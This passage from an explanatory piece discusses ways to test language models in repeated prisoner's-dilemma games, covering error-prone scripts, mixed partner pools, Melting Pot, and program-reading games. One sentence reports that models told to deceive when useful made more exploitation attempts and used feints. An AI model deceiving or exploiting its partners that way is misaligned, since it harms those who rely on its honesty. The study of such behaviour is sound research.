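The same study tested two arrangements that suit scripts even less. In one, the models proposed and voted on a mediator, a published plan that would move on behalf of any player who delegated to it. In the other, they proposed contracts under which players would pay one another depending on their moves. The scores were 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, both higher than with repetition. A script can follow a contract once it is in force, but to negotiate one it would need a rule for judging every proposal a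 model might write.

### Designs between scripts and live partners

Several designs combine some of the control of TFT with some of the realism of a live partner.

**Scripts with errors.** Testers can use a script that sometimes defects by mistake to see how a subject responds to unprovoked defection. Random mistakes are inefficient in short games. If tit-for-tat defects by mistake 5% of the time, 63% of ten-round games with a steady cooperator contain no mistake in the first nine rounds, when the subject could still respond, so the tester learns nothing from those games about the subject's response.

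It is better to schedule the defection for a fixed round. Suppose TFT defects in round four of ten regardless of what the subject has done, and follows its usual rule in every other round. A subject that keeps cooperating earns 27 points. One that plays TFT earns 24, because the two players take turns defecting until the end, and one that plays GRIM earns 19. Every subject that has cooperated up to round four faces the same betrayal, and the three responses are easy to tell apart. Forgiving also earns more than retaliating, which it did not against the defect-once script that GPT-4 faced. The tester gives up very little with this design, though the partner still cannot learn.

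**Mixed pools.** Drawing each partner from a pool makes the subject work out whom it is facing, as it would with strangers. But the best response then depends on the mix. Suppose partners play either ALLC or GRIM in a game of ten known rounds. If the two are equally common, a subject that defects from some round onwards earns an average of 32 points whichever round it picks. If ALLC is more common, the subject should defect from the start, and if GRIM is more common, it should wait until round ten. A tester who doesn't tell the subject the mix can't fairly call either choice a mistake.

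Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, places agents among background agents they have not met, which researchers trained separately and then froze. These partners can behave in ways no tester would think to script, and the test stays repeatable. But they have no readable rule, so the tester has to estimate the best response by training another agent. The drop from 220 points to 120–130 in rock-paper-scissors is a good reason to hold some partners back in any test, including one that uses only simple scripts.

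In the games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied, each player submits a program to play for it, and the subject can read its partner's program. The subject therefore doesn't have to guess its partner's rule, provided it can understand code. To test whether language models can, the researchers gave twelve models from 2024 and 2025 the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

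The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% after the researchers replaced the strategies' class names and 84.2% after they scrambled every name in the code. This means the models weren't just recognising the words "tit for tat", though they might still have recognised a familiar structure. The models did worse on strategies that use randomness. This may be partly due to errors in the answer key, since a program that defects 5% of the time cooperates for ten rounds in 60% of games, so the answer marked correct could depend on luck.

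The correct answer is the same for ALLC and GRIM, so a model could score 100% on the question without being able to tell which of them it can safely exploit.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models rewrite their programs. In each of ten stages, a model saw its opponent's previous program, wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into code that played ten rounds. The partner adapted from stage to stage, but every version of its program was saved, so a researcher could read why it had defected. Models instructed to deceive when it would help made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

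Of these designs, this one comes closest to combining a partner that adapts with behavior whose cause the tester can read. Its main drawbacks are that the subject no longer has to infer anything from its partner's moves, and that few real partners publish their code. Every player in the experiment also ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so the results don't show how a model would fare against an opponent that writes programs differently.
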